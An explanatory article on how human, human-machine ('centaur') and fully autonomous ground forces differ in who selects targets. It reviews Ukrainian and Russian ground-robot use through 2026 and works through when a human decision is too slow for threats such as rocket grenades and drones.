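# Human, centaur and fully autonomous ground forces: speed, complexity and morality

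## What are human, centaur and fully autonomous ground forces?

Ground forces are the infantry, tanks, artillery and supply units that a military uses to fight on land. For most of history, people did all the fighting in these units and made every decision to attack. A unit that still works this way is a human force, though it can still use a lot of technology. For example, an infantryman who picks out a tank and launches a guided missile at it belongs to a human force, because he chose the target.

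Armies now also field robots, including uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), which makes two other kinds of force possible. In a centaur force, people and machines fight in the same unit, and the people direct the machines. In a fully autonomous force, machines select and attack targets without a person approving or supervising each attack.

Placing human, centaur and fully autonomous ground forces on a single line from many people to none causes a lot of confusion, because it mixes up who is physically present in the fight with who decides to attack.

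### Presence and control

Writers on military robots classify human control by the person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon selects a target and fires at it. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks by itself and nobody can stop it in time.

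Sometimes the difference lies in orders, not hardware. The American C-RAM, a Gatling gun that a radar and a computer aim at incoming rockets and mortar shells, can destroy its targets without supervision. But Sparrow and Henschke (2023) explain in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of shooting at friendly forces, so the human is in the loop. Presumably a new order could put the human on the loop instead, without any change to the gun.

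These categories do not depend on where the people are. Robots can assault a position with no soldier nearby and still have a human in the loop throughout, if operators steer them and fire their guns by remote control over a radio, satellite or cable link. People can also be present and in danger while a machine selects the targets. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who became an analyst of military robotics, counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire by themselves under human supervision, such as the Patriot air-defence missile. In *Ground Robotics*, a set of briefing slides, he notes that the supervisors are on the same site as the weapon.

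*Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), a student study at the US Army War College, similarly separates autonomy from robotics. Its "level of autonomy" scale runs from in the loop to out of the loop, and its "level of robotics" scale runs from pure software to machines that move around in the world. The distinction matters in practice because software that ranks targets on a headquarters screen may have more influence on who dies than a walking robot that carries water.

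A machine's intelligence also does not determine how much control people have over it. Scharre's slides compare a landmine with a toaster, both simple automatic devices that perform different tasks. The landmine leaves humans out of the loop, because nobody approves the explosion once a soldier has buried it. Scharre therefore holds that no machine is "fully autonomous" at everything, and that one should always ask which task it performs autonomously. In a fully autonomous ground force, that task is selecting and attacking targets, though people may well still refuel the machines.

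The Pentagon defines autonomy differently. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them. A Patriot battery firing by itself under supervision is therefore an autonomous weapon to the Pentagon, although a unit that keeps a person watching each engagement is a centaur force in the sense above. The 2023 revision changed "human operator", the 2012 wording, to "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the operator is still a person by definition.

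Disagreements over "autonomous weapons" are often about which of these meanings is intended. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that the term has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower categories under it.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that ends in an attack the "kill chain". In a simple form it has five steps:

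1. Find: notice that something is there.
2. Identify: establish what it is, whether an enemy soldier, a comrade, a civilian or someone trying to surrender.
3. Decide: settle whether to attack it, now and with this weapon.
4. Fire.
5. Assess: look at the result and judge whether to fire again.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, listed functions that engineers have automated in weapons, including tracking possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to its target. An army can automate one of these functions and leave the others to people.

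Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon onto a target, usually over the last stretch of its flight. It looks more autonomous than it is, because it does part of the firing but doesn't choose the target. If the radio link drops in the final seconds, the weapon flies on and hits the target a person has already chosen.

The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, is a loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. Scharre classes it as fully autonomous. A person launches it, but nobody has yet chosen the particular radar it will hit. Knowing that a human fired a weapon is therefore not enough to classify it, and one also has to ask what that person knew about the target at the time.

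Driving is not one of the five steps, so a UGV that finds its own way around craters is autonomous at driving even if a person picks every target it shoots at. Autonomy in flight is also separate from autonomy in targeting. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, contrasts the Predator drone, which a pilot on the ground flies by stick and rudder, with the Global Hawk, which largely flies itself while a person directs it by keyboard and mouse. The Global Hawk has more autonomy in flight, but it is an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Similarly, film of a robot crossing a field with nobody at the controls is evidence only about how it navigates.

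### One trench, three attackers

Suppose an army wants to take an enemy trench one kilometre away. It could send an infantry platoon of about thirty soldiers under a lieutenant.

The platoon crosses the open ground on foot. The lieutenant decides where to cross and when to open fire. Once they are in the trench, individual soldiers make most of the decisions to shoot. A soldier coming round a corner has to judge whether the man there is reaching for a rifle or putting his hands up.

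The platoon could also use armed robots under remote control. The operators stay in cover at the starting point, watch through the robots' cameras, and fire the weapons themselves. The robots may go in alone or with riflemen behind them. This changes who is present but not who has control, since a person still approves every attack. The operator faces the same question about the man at the corner, but with less danger to himself and a worse view.

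In the last version, the army sends robots that choose their own targets. A commander still decides to attack this trench and sets limits beforehand on the area, the time window and the types of target. The software then compares sensor data with its stored target types, and the robot fires if the match is good enough. Whoever set the system up, perhaps weeks earlier, considered people like the man at the corner, but nobody considers him individually.

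| Who does it? | Infantry platoon | Platoon with remotely controlled robots | Robots that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the attack on the trench | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Find | Soldiers on the spot | Operators, through cameras | Sensors and software |
| Identify | Soldiers on the spot | Operators, on a screen | Software |
| Decide to attack this target | Soldier or lieutenant | Operator or lieutenant | Software, within preset limits |
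| Fire | Soldier | Operator, over the link | Software |
| Assess | Soldiers on the spot | Operators, through cameras | Software |

The top row is the same in every column. Even a fully autonomous force does not start its own battles in any version that armies seriously discuss, and Scharre (in the 2015 article) expects people to stay in command "at the mission level". The columns differ in who or what makes the decision about each particular target.

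Some forces fall between the columns. If the robots in the last column have a supervisor with a working stop button and enough time to press it, the human is on the loop and the unit is a centaur force again. If the enemy jams the radio link in the middle column, the robots need instructions for what to do without their operators. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its link would not select new targets by itself. If the software did allow this, the same robots would belong in the last column from the moment the jamming began. In his slides, Scharre treats it as one of the real decisions ahead how much freedom a machine out of contact should have to attack targets that turn up or to return fire.

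The reasons for moving along the two scales also differ. Taking the person off the vehicle lets a commander accept more risk and can allow a smaller, faster or stealthier machine. According to Scharre, the vehicle then lacks a human brain on board and depends on either a communications link or automation. The main reasons to take the person out of the loop are speed and the ability to keep operating when the link fails. An army that only wants to keep its soldiers out of the trench can use remote control as long as the link holds.

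Progress along the two scales may also be uneven. Sparrow and Henschke argue that AI "heads" are ahead of robot "bodies", and that the gap is most apparent on land. Mud, snow, forest and rubble are hard for robots, and jobs such as clearing a building still required people when they wrote in 2023. Recognising a tank from several sensor feeds is comparatively easy for software. If they are right, ground robots may have more trouble crossing terrain than identifying targets. This is much truer of some targets than others, though, because telling a tank from a lorry is much easier than recognising a surrender.

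### Where "centaur" comes from

The centaur of Greek myth has a man's head and torso on a horse's body. The word came into military writing through chess. In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM computer. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a new format that gave each player a PC running the chess program of his choice. Kasparov wrote in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the idea was to combine the best of man and machine. The computer guarded against tactical blunders, which left the players free to think about strategy.

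Kasparov called this "Advanced Chess". Later writers often credit him with coining "centaur" too, but the evidence is thin, and the word does not appear in his 2010 account. O'Toole (2026) found players using "Centaur" for computer-assisted chess in a December 2001 online discussion, apparently as a term already in use, and reported this in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Another list member found a 2003 newspaper report about a "Centaur Room" on a chess website, but could neither confirm nor refute that Kasparov coined the term.

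Scharre adopted the word in his 2015 article, where he advised militaries to learn from these hybrid teams. (He wrote that Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in both 1996 and 1997, but Kasparov says he narrowly won the first match.) Scharre argued that machines are fast and precise but "brittle", meaning that they fail, often badly, in conditions their programmers didn't foresee. People are slower but cope better with ambiguity. A team should therefore beat either alone, as mixed chess teams had beaten the strongest computers. Sparrow and Henschke credit him with the phrase "centaur warfighting", the title of a law journal article he published in 2016.

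The term "centaur" broadened when it moved from chess to military use. A centaur chess player consults the machine but makes every move personally, which in military terms is a human in the loop. Scharre also applied the term to weapons with a human on the loop, and Sparrow and Henschke read him as allowing even more distant supervision, so long as the machines remain under "meaningful human control", the demand that people control force in substance and not only in form. His slides also distinguish "cognitive teaming", in which humans and machines share the thinking, as in chess, from "physical teaming", which mixes crewed vehicles with expendable robotic ones and has no counterpart in chess, where players face no physical danger. Sparrow and Henschke expect the opposite arrangement, the minotaur team, in which an AI system directs the people.

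Mick Ryan, then a major general in the Australian Army, wrote about both kinds of teaming in armies. In *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Ryan (2018) called it a "near certainty" that by mid-century ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots and that AI would shape their commanders' decisions. The study examines why armies are moving towards human-machine teams and the opportunities and challenges involved, as groundwork for later detailed analysis of the people, equipment, training and doctrine these teams would need. In an article in April 2018, Ryan predicted that differences in military culture, strategy and public expectations would lead armies to adopt different mixtures of humans and machines, and he thought this variety useful because allies could learn from one another. His study is a planning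 document and does not report a trial comparing different kinds of force.

Brian Michelson, a retired US Army colonel, imagined such a trial in his novel *Warbot 1.0* (2020). In 2033 China has toppled the government of the Philippines, and American troops are helping to retake Manila. Both sides have armed robots. The Americans work in human-AI teams, the Chinese rely on AI alone, and the Americans win. This is not evidence that human-AI teams are better, because Michelson chose the outcome. The Americans in the story also have a better AI intelligence system, which is easier to train and adapts faster, so teaming is not the only difference between the two sides. M. A. Thomas of the Air Force Cyber College, who reviewed the novel for Air University, thought it gave AI too much credit by having it work largely without error, even when predicting how people will behave.

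## What do ground robots do in Ukraine, and who controls them?

Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, and only a small number fight. In the combat cases that Ukrainian units have described in detail, a person steers the robot and fires its weapon by remote control. These units are centaur forces with a human in the loop, even when no infantryman goes near the enemy.

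### Mostly supply runs

Ukrainian units log their robot missions in DELTA, the armed forces' digital system for following the battle and planning operations. Monthly missions grew more than tenfold in eleven months, from 2,931 in November 2025 to 31,398 in October 2026. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) gives the November figure, using statistics from the state defence-technology initiative Brave1. The news site Слово и дело reported the October figure in *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives two figures for the months between, 7,511 in January and 25,143 in August.

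Ukraine uses ground robots mainly because aerial drones now watch and attack whatever moves near the front. Kabachynskyi describes a "kill zone" 10 to 20 kilometres deep in which pickup trucks and armoured vehicles often cannot operate. A robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms of cargo across it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reports that robots handle 90 per cent of logistics in the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad.

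The 9,000 or so missions of March 2026 were overwhelmingly, and perhaps entirely, supply and evacuation runs. News reports disagree about whether they were armed because the ministry called them "combat and logistical missions" in *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). The tasks it listed there were ammunition delivery, other supply work and casualty evacuation. In September it published the March figure again, as 9,072, under "logistics and evacuation missions".

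Kabachynskyi put evacuations at dozens a month at the start of the year, which would be around one mission in a hundred. The ministry's monthly figures don't count combat missions separately. By September, Ukrainian soldiers had carried out "dozens" of robot assaults in all, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. In *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026), Roman Tkachenko, co-founder of the manufacturer Tencore, said in July that "a very small number" of the more than 4,000 robots his company had delivered were in combat roles.

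Some of the growth may come from more units reporting. Units earn points for each logged mission and can exchange them for drones and other equipment, so they have a good reason to log everything. Between November and March, the number of units using robots rose from 67 to 167. Missions per unit rose only from about 44 to about 54 a month, so most of the increase in that period came from new units joining. The ministry does verify each mission before awarding points.

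Ground robots are also still a minor part of a war dominated by aerial drones. By 1 October, Ukrainian forces had logged over 3 million strike missions and just over 1 million supply flights by aerial drones in DELTA's mission-planning module, compared with nearly 168,000 supply missions by ground robots (РБК-Україна, *Зростання в 9 разів*, 2026).

Robots make tens of thousands of runs a month, which would save many lives even if only a small fraction of soldiers would have died on the same trips. President Volodymyr Zelensky exaggerated when he claimed in the spring that 22,000 robot missions had saved lives 22,000 times, since many soldiers would have survived.

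### Two prisoners in the Kharkiv region

In the summer of 2025, Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region surrendered to drones and ground robots from Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. UNN's *First documented case* relays the brigade's own account. Explosive ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small explosive drones that a pilot flies using an onboard camera, attacked the Russian fortifications. When another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the survivors surrendered to avoid being blown up, and aerial drones led them to the Ukrainian lines.

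Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, the brigade's unit of armed ground robots. He told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko of CNN (*'Robots don't bleed'*) that his side took the position "without a single shot being fired". This seems to conflict with the brigade's description of the bombardment, unless he meant only gunfire. He also claimed this was the first time robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, which the journalists considered hard to corroborate.

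The two prisoners in CNN's account surrendered to robots and drones controlled by a pilot some miles behind the front. A person could therefore see that the men had given up, whereas an autonomous machine would have had to recognise the surrender itself.

A second Ukrainian brigade, Khartiia, has a claim to the first assault by robots alone. *The Wall Street Journal* watched the brigade's footage, and 404 Media summarised the report in *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*. Khartiia used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. Russian FPV drones nearly destroyed one robot, which fired back at the Russian line with a machine gun. The brigade took the position, then sent people in to secure it.

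### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The best-known defensive case also comes from NC13. According to the 3rd Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, a single robot defended a crossroads against Russian attacks for 45 days in summer 2025. It was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Its operator sat about 10 kilometres away, as Washington Technology reported in *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026).

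Over the 45 days, the robot, a machine gun on tracks, drove forward to the crossroads each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. It also needed light maintenance and a fresh battery every two days. A drone overhead spotted Russian movement and relayed targeting data to the operator (Small Wars Journal, *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could*, 2026). What the corps called a "fully robotic defensive operation" therefore relied on a drone crew and a gunner in a shelter.

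This is still impressive if true, because the robot replaced an infantry team that would have spent six weeks under fire. Dozens of articles have reported it, but Euromaidan Press, in *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, traced the story to an interview that NC13's commander gave to DevDroid, the company that makes the robot. The commander and the company both had an obvious interest in reporting success. The corps later released video of the robot in action, which supports the claim that it fought there but can't prove that it stopped every attack.

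### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi was a Ukrainian counter-offensive around the town of Lyman, in the north of the Donetsk region. It began in May 2026, and the corps made it public in September. On 14 October the corps announced that the fourth and final stage was over, and its commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, claimed that the operation had recovered 277 square kilometres.

Ground robots cleared anti-personnel mines from about 30 kilometres of routes. TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* (2026) reports the military's estimate that this would normally have taken two full engineering companies several days. NC13 also attacked with robots that each carried two grenade launchers. The operators fired at Russian positions from a distance, then drove the robots into the fortifications and blew them up (Defence24, *28 robots for an assault*, 2026).

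In the most unusual episode, heavy bomber drones carried small wheeled robots, nicknamed Gryphons, more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines. The corps claimed that the robots caused casualties among troops who were not expecting a ground attack there. TechRadar's headline is misleading because it only describes where the soldiers were, and people still flew the drones and planned the attack.

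It is impossible to tell how much robots contributed to Ukraine's recapture of the 277 square kilometres. Infantry also took part, and *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) describes the robots as clearing the way for them. Electronic-warfare units reportedly disrupted more than 20,000 Russian drone missions, which would have helped every Ukrainian soldier and machine in the area. Russia also held some of the ground only loosely. According to *Без жодного піхотинця* (Фокус, 2026), Russian soldiers had infiltrated the first 85 square kilometres in ones and twos. Retaking that area meant finding these men rather than storming a trench line. All of these results are Ukrainian claims.

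### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

The largest reported robot assault is also the least certain. On 1 November 2026 the pro-Russian blogger Yuri Podolyaka circulated footage of Ukrainian ground robots under attack. Four days later a Russian military channel said Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps had sent 28 robots against Russia's 20th Combined Arms Army near Lyman. According to the channel, eighteen carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. It said that Russian reconnaissance spotted them and that drones repelled the attack. A Ukrainian website that relied on Russian material dated the fight to 28 October.

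Defence24 found no Ukrainian confirmation by 6 November. It also noted that the exact location and the role of Ukrainian infantry and aerial drones remained uncertain. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of analysts who study war footage, linked the video to the Lyman area because the material named a Russian division.

About a week after the fight, a Ukrainian commentator gave a more favourable account in NV's *Ветер больших перемен* (2026). He argued that the verified footage doesn't show the destruction of all 28 robots. He also claimed that neighbouring Russian units rushed to help, which let Ukrainian troops take a position on one flank. If this is right, the robots served as a diversion even though they failed to break through. But he gave no evidence for the gain on the flank and admitted that he didn't know which operation the assault belonged to.

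Other Ukrainian media reported the assault as fact. 24 Канал, in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, called it unprecedented and said no Ukrainian infantryman took part. Much of this coverage relies on the same Russian posts, so it adds little. In late November, a spokesman for the 3rd Assault Brigade discussed the fighting near Lyman at some length. In the remarks UA.News published in *Russians are trying to regain lost ground in the Lyman area*, he mentioned Vivaldi but not a 28-robot assault. The footage makes it likely that Russian drones hit a large group of robots somewhere in the area, but the number of robots, their purpose and the outcome remain Russian claims.

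### How operators control the robots, and how the links fail

Ukraine's defence ministry, as Фокус explains, defines a ground robot as the vehicle together with its control station, signal repeater and communications equipment. The operator sees through a camera mounted low on the vehicle, so tall grass or the edge of a crater can hide an enemy a few metres away. A reconnaissance drone shows the same ground from above, so the team can lose its view of the fight by losing either the robot's link or the drone.

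Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, named connectivity in May 2026 as the main constraint on ground robots, ahead of the vehicles themselves. Terrain, buildings and lines of trees interfere with the radio signal, and a robot that loses its link drops out of the mission (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics*, 2026). An aerial drone has less trouble because it usually has a clear line back to its pilot, which a robot in a ditch lacks. A repeater on high ground or on another drone can restore the link, but then the enemy can disable the robot by destroying the repeater.

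The enemy can also jam the radio by transmitting noise on the frequencies the robot uses. The noise only has to drown out the signal that reaches the robot, so if trees and hills have weakened that signal, a weaker or more distant jammer is enough.

A satellite link avoids the hills between operator and robot because the signal comes from above. It needs a reasonably open view of the sky, so it can fail in dense woodland or inside a building. It also makes the army dependent on whoever runs the satellites. SpaceX limits its Starlink service on Ukrainian drones to speeds of 161 kilometres an hour, according to РБК-Україна. No ground robot goes that fast, but SpaceX could presumably set other limits that would affect ground robots.

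The remaining option is a fibre-optic cable, which the robot unwinds behind it as it moves. The enemy can't jam it, because the commands travel as light inside the glass. But the cable can snag on rubble or be cut by a shell or a passing vehicle, and its length limits how far the robot can go.

### What the software decides

Software already finds some targets. In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said that DELTA had gained an AI platform that automatically detects enemy vehicles (LB.ua, *Шмигаль*, 2025). The platform helps people at headquarters notice a tank, but it does not decide whether to attack and does not run on ground robots.

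The pilot of an aerial drone with terminal guidance marks a target on the screen, and the software then follows that patch of the image. This helps because an attacking drone often loses its radio link just before impact, when it drops behind trees or buildings or comes close to a jammer on the target vehicle. But because the software follows an image, smoke, a decoy or a tree in front of the target can mislead it, and the pilot may no longer have a link to correct the mistake.

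Ground robots gain less from this kind of software. After the link fails, a flying drone only has to cover a few hundred metres of open air, whereas a ground robot would have to find its own way around craters, wire and fallen trees. Some Ukrainian robots may be able to do this. 24 Канал claims that the Gryphons move "autonomously" towards their assigned targets after landing, but it cites nobody for this. Even if the claim is true, it only means that the robots drive themselves, and the phrase "assigned targets" implies that somebody else chose the targets.

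None of these operations is a verified case of a ground robot choosing its own targets. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since an army might not announce it, and video of a robot firing does not show who or what made the decision. But NC13, which has probably done more than any other unit to publicise fighting robots, is openly sceptical of letting them choose targets. Zinkevych told CNN that a human must always make the final decision. He doubted that a machine could reliably tell friend from foe and worried about malfunctions.

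Even so, the radio links create pressure towards more autonomy. 24 Канал argues that larger assaults will require either fibre-optic control or some AI on board, because radio is so unreliable near the ground. This argument doesn't depend on machines choosing targets better than people, or on how long a human takes to decide.

### Russian ground robots

Russia has armed robots too. In March 2024, Russian troops used tracked robots carrying automatic grenade launchers to support an assault near Avdiivka, in the Donetsk region. Later models include the Kurier and the Impuls. According to Фокус, there is no confirmed case of a Russian attack with dozens of combat robots at once.

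In October 2025 the state news agency ТАСС, in *Инженеры "Запада" завершили подготовку многофункциональных наземных дронов*, relayed a Russian defence ministry announcement that soldiers in one engineer regiment had prepared tracked robots with light machine guns and automatic grenade launchers, and had practised firing them by remote control. The same vehicles could lay mines, carry supplies, evacuate the wounded or serve as moving bombs. The ministry also praised their increased "autonomous" operation, which in context refers to how long they run before servicing, not to choosing targets.

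Zinkevych believes Russia is behind in ground robots but catching up. He expects the advantage to go to whichever side can produce and use them in large numbers for longest, regardless of who invented them.

### Losses and the need for infantry

Ground robots are smaller and harder to spot than a truck or an armoured vehicle, but they are slow and drones can destroy them easily. In the ТАСС report, Russian scouts saw a robot carrying ammunition near Lyman and guided a drone onto it while it was moving. The operator controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable, so jamming would not have saved the robot.

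It is unclear how long a typical robot survives. One Ukrainian soldier reported that his unit used a single Termit, Tencore's supply robot, for 18 trips in a month (Lowy Institute, *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*). It spent 88.5 hours on the move, or about five hours a trip, which is a long time to be visible from the air. But this robot was probably unusually lucky or well run. The Modern War Institute estimates that frontline units received 15,000 robots in 2025, while the ministry recorded only 7,511 missions in January 2026, or about one mission for every two robots delivered the year before. Many of the delivered robots must have been destroyed, broken, waiting for an operator or used on missions nobody logged, and it would help a great deal to know the proportions.

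Losing a robot is much easier to accept than losing a crew. If Russian drones did destroy all 28 robots near Lyman, the attack failed without killing the 28 or more soldiers who might otherwise have been in front. This may encourage commanders to try attacks that they would never order with infantry. It doesn't make those attacks more likely to succeed, and an assault with 28 remotely controlled robots presumably occupies many trained operators.

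Holding ground is harder for robots than attacking it. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry support. In the 45-day defence, the best counterexample, the robot controlled a crossroads by fire and returned to cover every evening. It could not search a cellar, dig a new position or guard a prisoner. Khartiia needed people to secure the position its robots had attacked, and soldiers are still fighting over the ground Ukraine regained in Vivaldi.

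Ukrainian commanders mostly talk about reducing their need for infantry, not eliminating it. Zinkevych's goal for 2026 was to replace a third of them with drones and robots. Biletskyi has argued that units that make full use of ground robots could cut their need for frontline infantry by up to 30 per cent by the end of the year, and perhaps by 80 per cent eventually, though the second figure is a guess about future technology. Even Biletskyi, whose corps uses more ground robots than any other, says they can't replace soldiers completely.

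## When is a human decision too slow for ground combat?

A human decision is too slow when the threat arrives before a person can recognise it and respond, as with a rocket grenade fired at a tank from across a square. Human decisions are rarely too slow for an assault by ground robots, which move at roughly walking pace. Ukrainian operators sit kilometres behind their robots, and the few seconds they spend choosing a target barely change how long the assault takes.

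### The time budget

An attack takes time in five steps: a sensor or soldier detects something, the picture travels to the person deciding and the command travels back, that person recognises the target and approves the shot, the weapon aims, and the bullet or missile reaches the target. A person can stay in the loop only if the total is less than the time the threat allows.

For something that is approaching the defender, the time allowed is:

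(distance at first detection − distance at which the defender must stop it) ÷ speed

A human on the loop adds less delay than a human in the loop, because the machine keeps aiming while the person thinks. The person only has to intervene before the gun fires. But if they are distracted, the gun fires anyway, whereas with a human in the loop it would not fire without approval.

The table works through three cases, and for simplicity lets the threat come all the way to the defender.

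| Threat | Distance | Speed | Time allowed | Left after a five-second approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket grenade | 100 m | 250 m/s | 0.4 seconds | Nothing |
| Small attack drone | 200 m | 25 m/s | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Ground robot crossing open ground | 1 km | 5 km/h | 12 minutes | 11 minutes 55 seconds |

These speeds are round numbers, but the conclusions hold with more realistic ones. The RPG-7, the most common launcher, fires its grenade at about 115 metres a second, and a rocket motor then accelerates it to nearly 300. It probably averages closer to 200 over the first 100 metres, which gives the defender half a second. FPV drones can fly well above 25 metres a second, and at 40 the eight seconds fall to five. A robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour would cross in four minutes, so the approval would add about 2 per cent to the crossing time instead of under 1 per cent.

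In laboratory tests, people take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. That is more than half of the grenade's flight time in the table, and it doesn't include any time to judge what the light means.

### Active protection on tanks

Armies dealt with the rocket grenade by automating the decision to intercept it. Trophy, an Israeli system now also fitted to American Abrams tanks, is the best-known example of "active protection", which destroys incoming weapons before they hit the vehicle. Its radar detects the projectile, and a computer classifies it and calculates its path and the best point to intercept it. Trophy then fires a group of small explosively formed penetrators, metal slugs that an explosive charge shapes and throws. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), the American supplier's datasheet,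 lists guided anti-tank missiles, rocket grenades, recoilless-rifle rounds and one type of tank shell as Trophy's targets. The crew can see the threat on a display, but SlashGear's *Tank Trophy System Explained* notes that they don't have to do anything for Trophy to fire.

It is unclear how fast Trophy reacts. The military blog Below the Turret Ring (2017) attributes an estimate of 300 to 350 milliseconds to German Army experts, and puts the interception 10 to 30 metres from the vehicle. The website Military Machine says the whole sequence takes under 100 milliseconds. Neither is a strong source. If a grenade travels at 250 metres a second, the slower estimate means it would have to be fired from at least 85 to 120 metres away for Trophy to stop it. The faster estimate reduces this to between 35 and 55 metres. So Trophy, like a human, may be too slow to stop a shot from close enough, though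 a real grenade is slower at the start of its flight, which would give Trophy a bit longer.

Trophy seems to work. Military Machine dates its first confirmed combat interception to March 2011, near the Gaza border. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was more cautious about the version on the Abrams. Its *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank* gave a preliminary finding, from tests that began in the 2021 financial year, that Trophy intercepted "most of the incoming threats in basic range conditions". A test range presumably has less clutter than a street. DOT&E also wanted the Army to fix some problems with the system's suitability for everyday use.

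A tank crew using Trophy sit a metre or two from the weapon and watch it on a screen, but they are out of the loop for each interception because nobody could stop it in time. They make their decision earlier, when they switch the system on, and it matters because the blast and fragments could injure infantry walking beside the tank.

People object to Trophy much less than to other weapons that fire by themselves, probably because it shoots at a grenade and not at the man who fired it. Trophy also shows the crew where the grenade came from, and they may want to shoot back. The half-second deadline for stopping the grenade is no reason to automate this return fire, which is a separate attack with its own deadline. The gunner may need several seconds to reload, may have run away, or may be standing next to a family.

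### Eight seconds against a drone

An automatic anti-drone turret is a machine gun on a motorised mount, with cameras or radar to find the drone and software to aim ahead of it. Hitting a small drone with a hand-aimed gun is very hard, so most of the benefit comes from the automatic aiming. The American company Allen Control Systems makes one called the Bullfrog. In 2024 the company told *Wired* that a person approved the shot, but the turret could work fully autonomously if the government wanted it to.

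Eight seconds is just enough for this. Suppose, for illustration, that the turret takes one second to detect the drone, the operator takes three to recognise it and approve firing, and the gun takes one more to settle its aim. The bullets arrive a fraction of a second later, when the drone is about 70 metres away, and there may be time for a second burst. If trees hide the drone until it is 100 metres away, only four seconds are available, which is too short for the same sequence.

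An army in this position has a few options besides removing the person. It can place sensors further forward, because detecting the drone at 400 metres doubles the warning time to 16 seconds. It can hang nets over the road, which need no decision. It can let the turret fire unless a person vetoes it, rather than requiring approval first. Or an officer can decide in advance that the turret may fire at any small drone in a certain sector for the next hour. This is fast but relies on the officer knowing that no friendly drones will come through.

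A person can sometimes stay in the loop even against incoming rockets and mortar shells, as with the C-RAM gun. A mortar shell is often in the air for tens of seconds, whereas a rocket grenade fired at a tank is in the air for less than a second. According to Sparrow and Henschke, Scharre thinks that as autonomous systems speed up the fighting, it may become more common, and even necessary, for people to supervise such weapons without approving their fire.

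### Driving and shooting with a delay

Remote control delays every decision. Most of the delay comes from cameras, video compression and relays. Distance adds almost nothing on land, because a radio signal covers 10 kilometres in about 33 millionths of a second. But a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, adds about a quarter of a second to the picture and another quarter to the command. Satellites in low orbit, such as Starlink's, add far less.

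*Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (MacKenzie and Ware, 1993) measured how delay affects aiming. Volunteers moved a cursor onto targets on a screen while the computer delayed the cursor's response. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, they took 64 per cent longer than with almost none, and their error rate more than tripled. The delay also added more time on harder targets. The volunteers were using a mouse in a quiet room, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a machine gun on a moving robot, but delay almost certainly makes aiming slower and less accurate there too.

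Delay causes fewer problems when a robot drives slowly. At 5 kilometres an hour, it travels about 70 centimetres during a half-second delay, which an operator can allow for. At 40 kilometres an hour, it travels more than five metres. Ferrell's experiments on remote manipulation in the 1960s found that people facing a long delay tend to make a small movement and wait to see the result before making another. This keeps errors down but takes a lot of time.

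Delay affects shooting more because the target also moves. A man running at five metres a second covers two and a half metres during a half-second delay, so an operator who aims at where the picture shows him will miss. Software on the robot can correct for this by tracking a target the operator has marked, much as terminal guidance does for drones. This removes much of the speed advantage that a fully autonomous robot would otherwise have.

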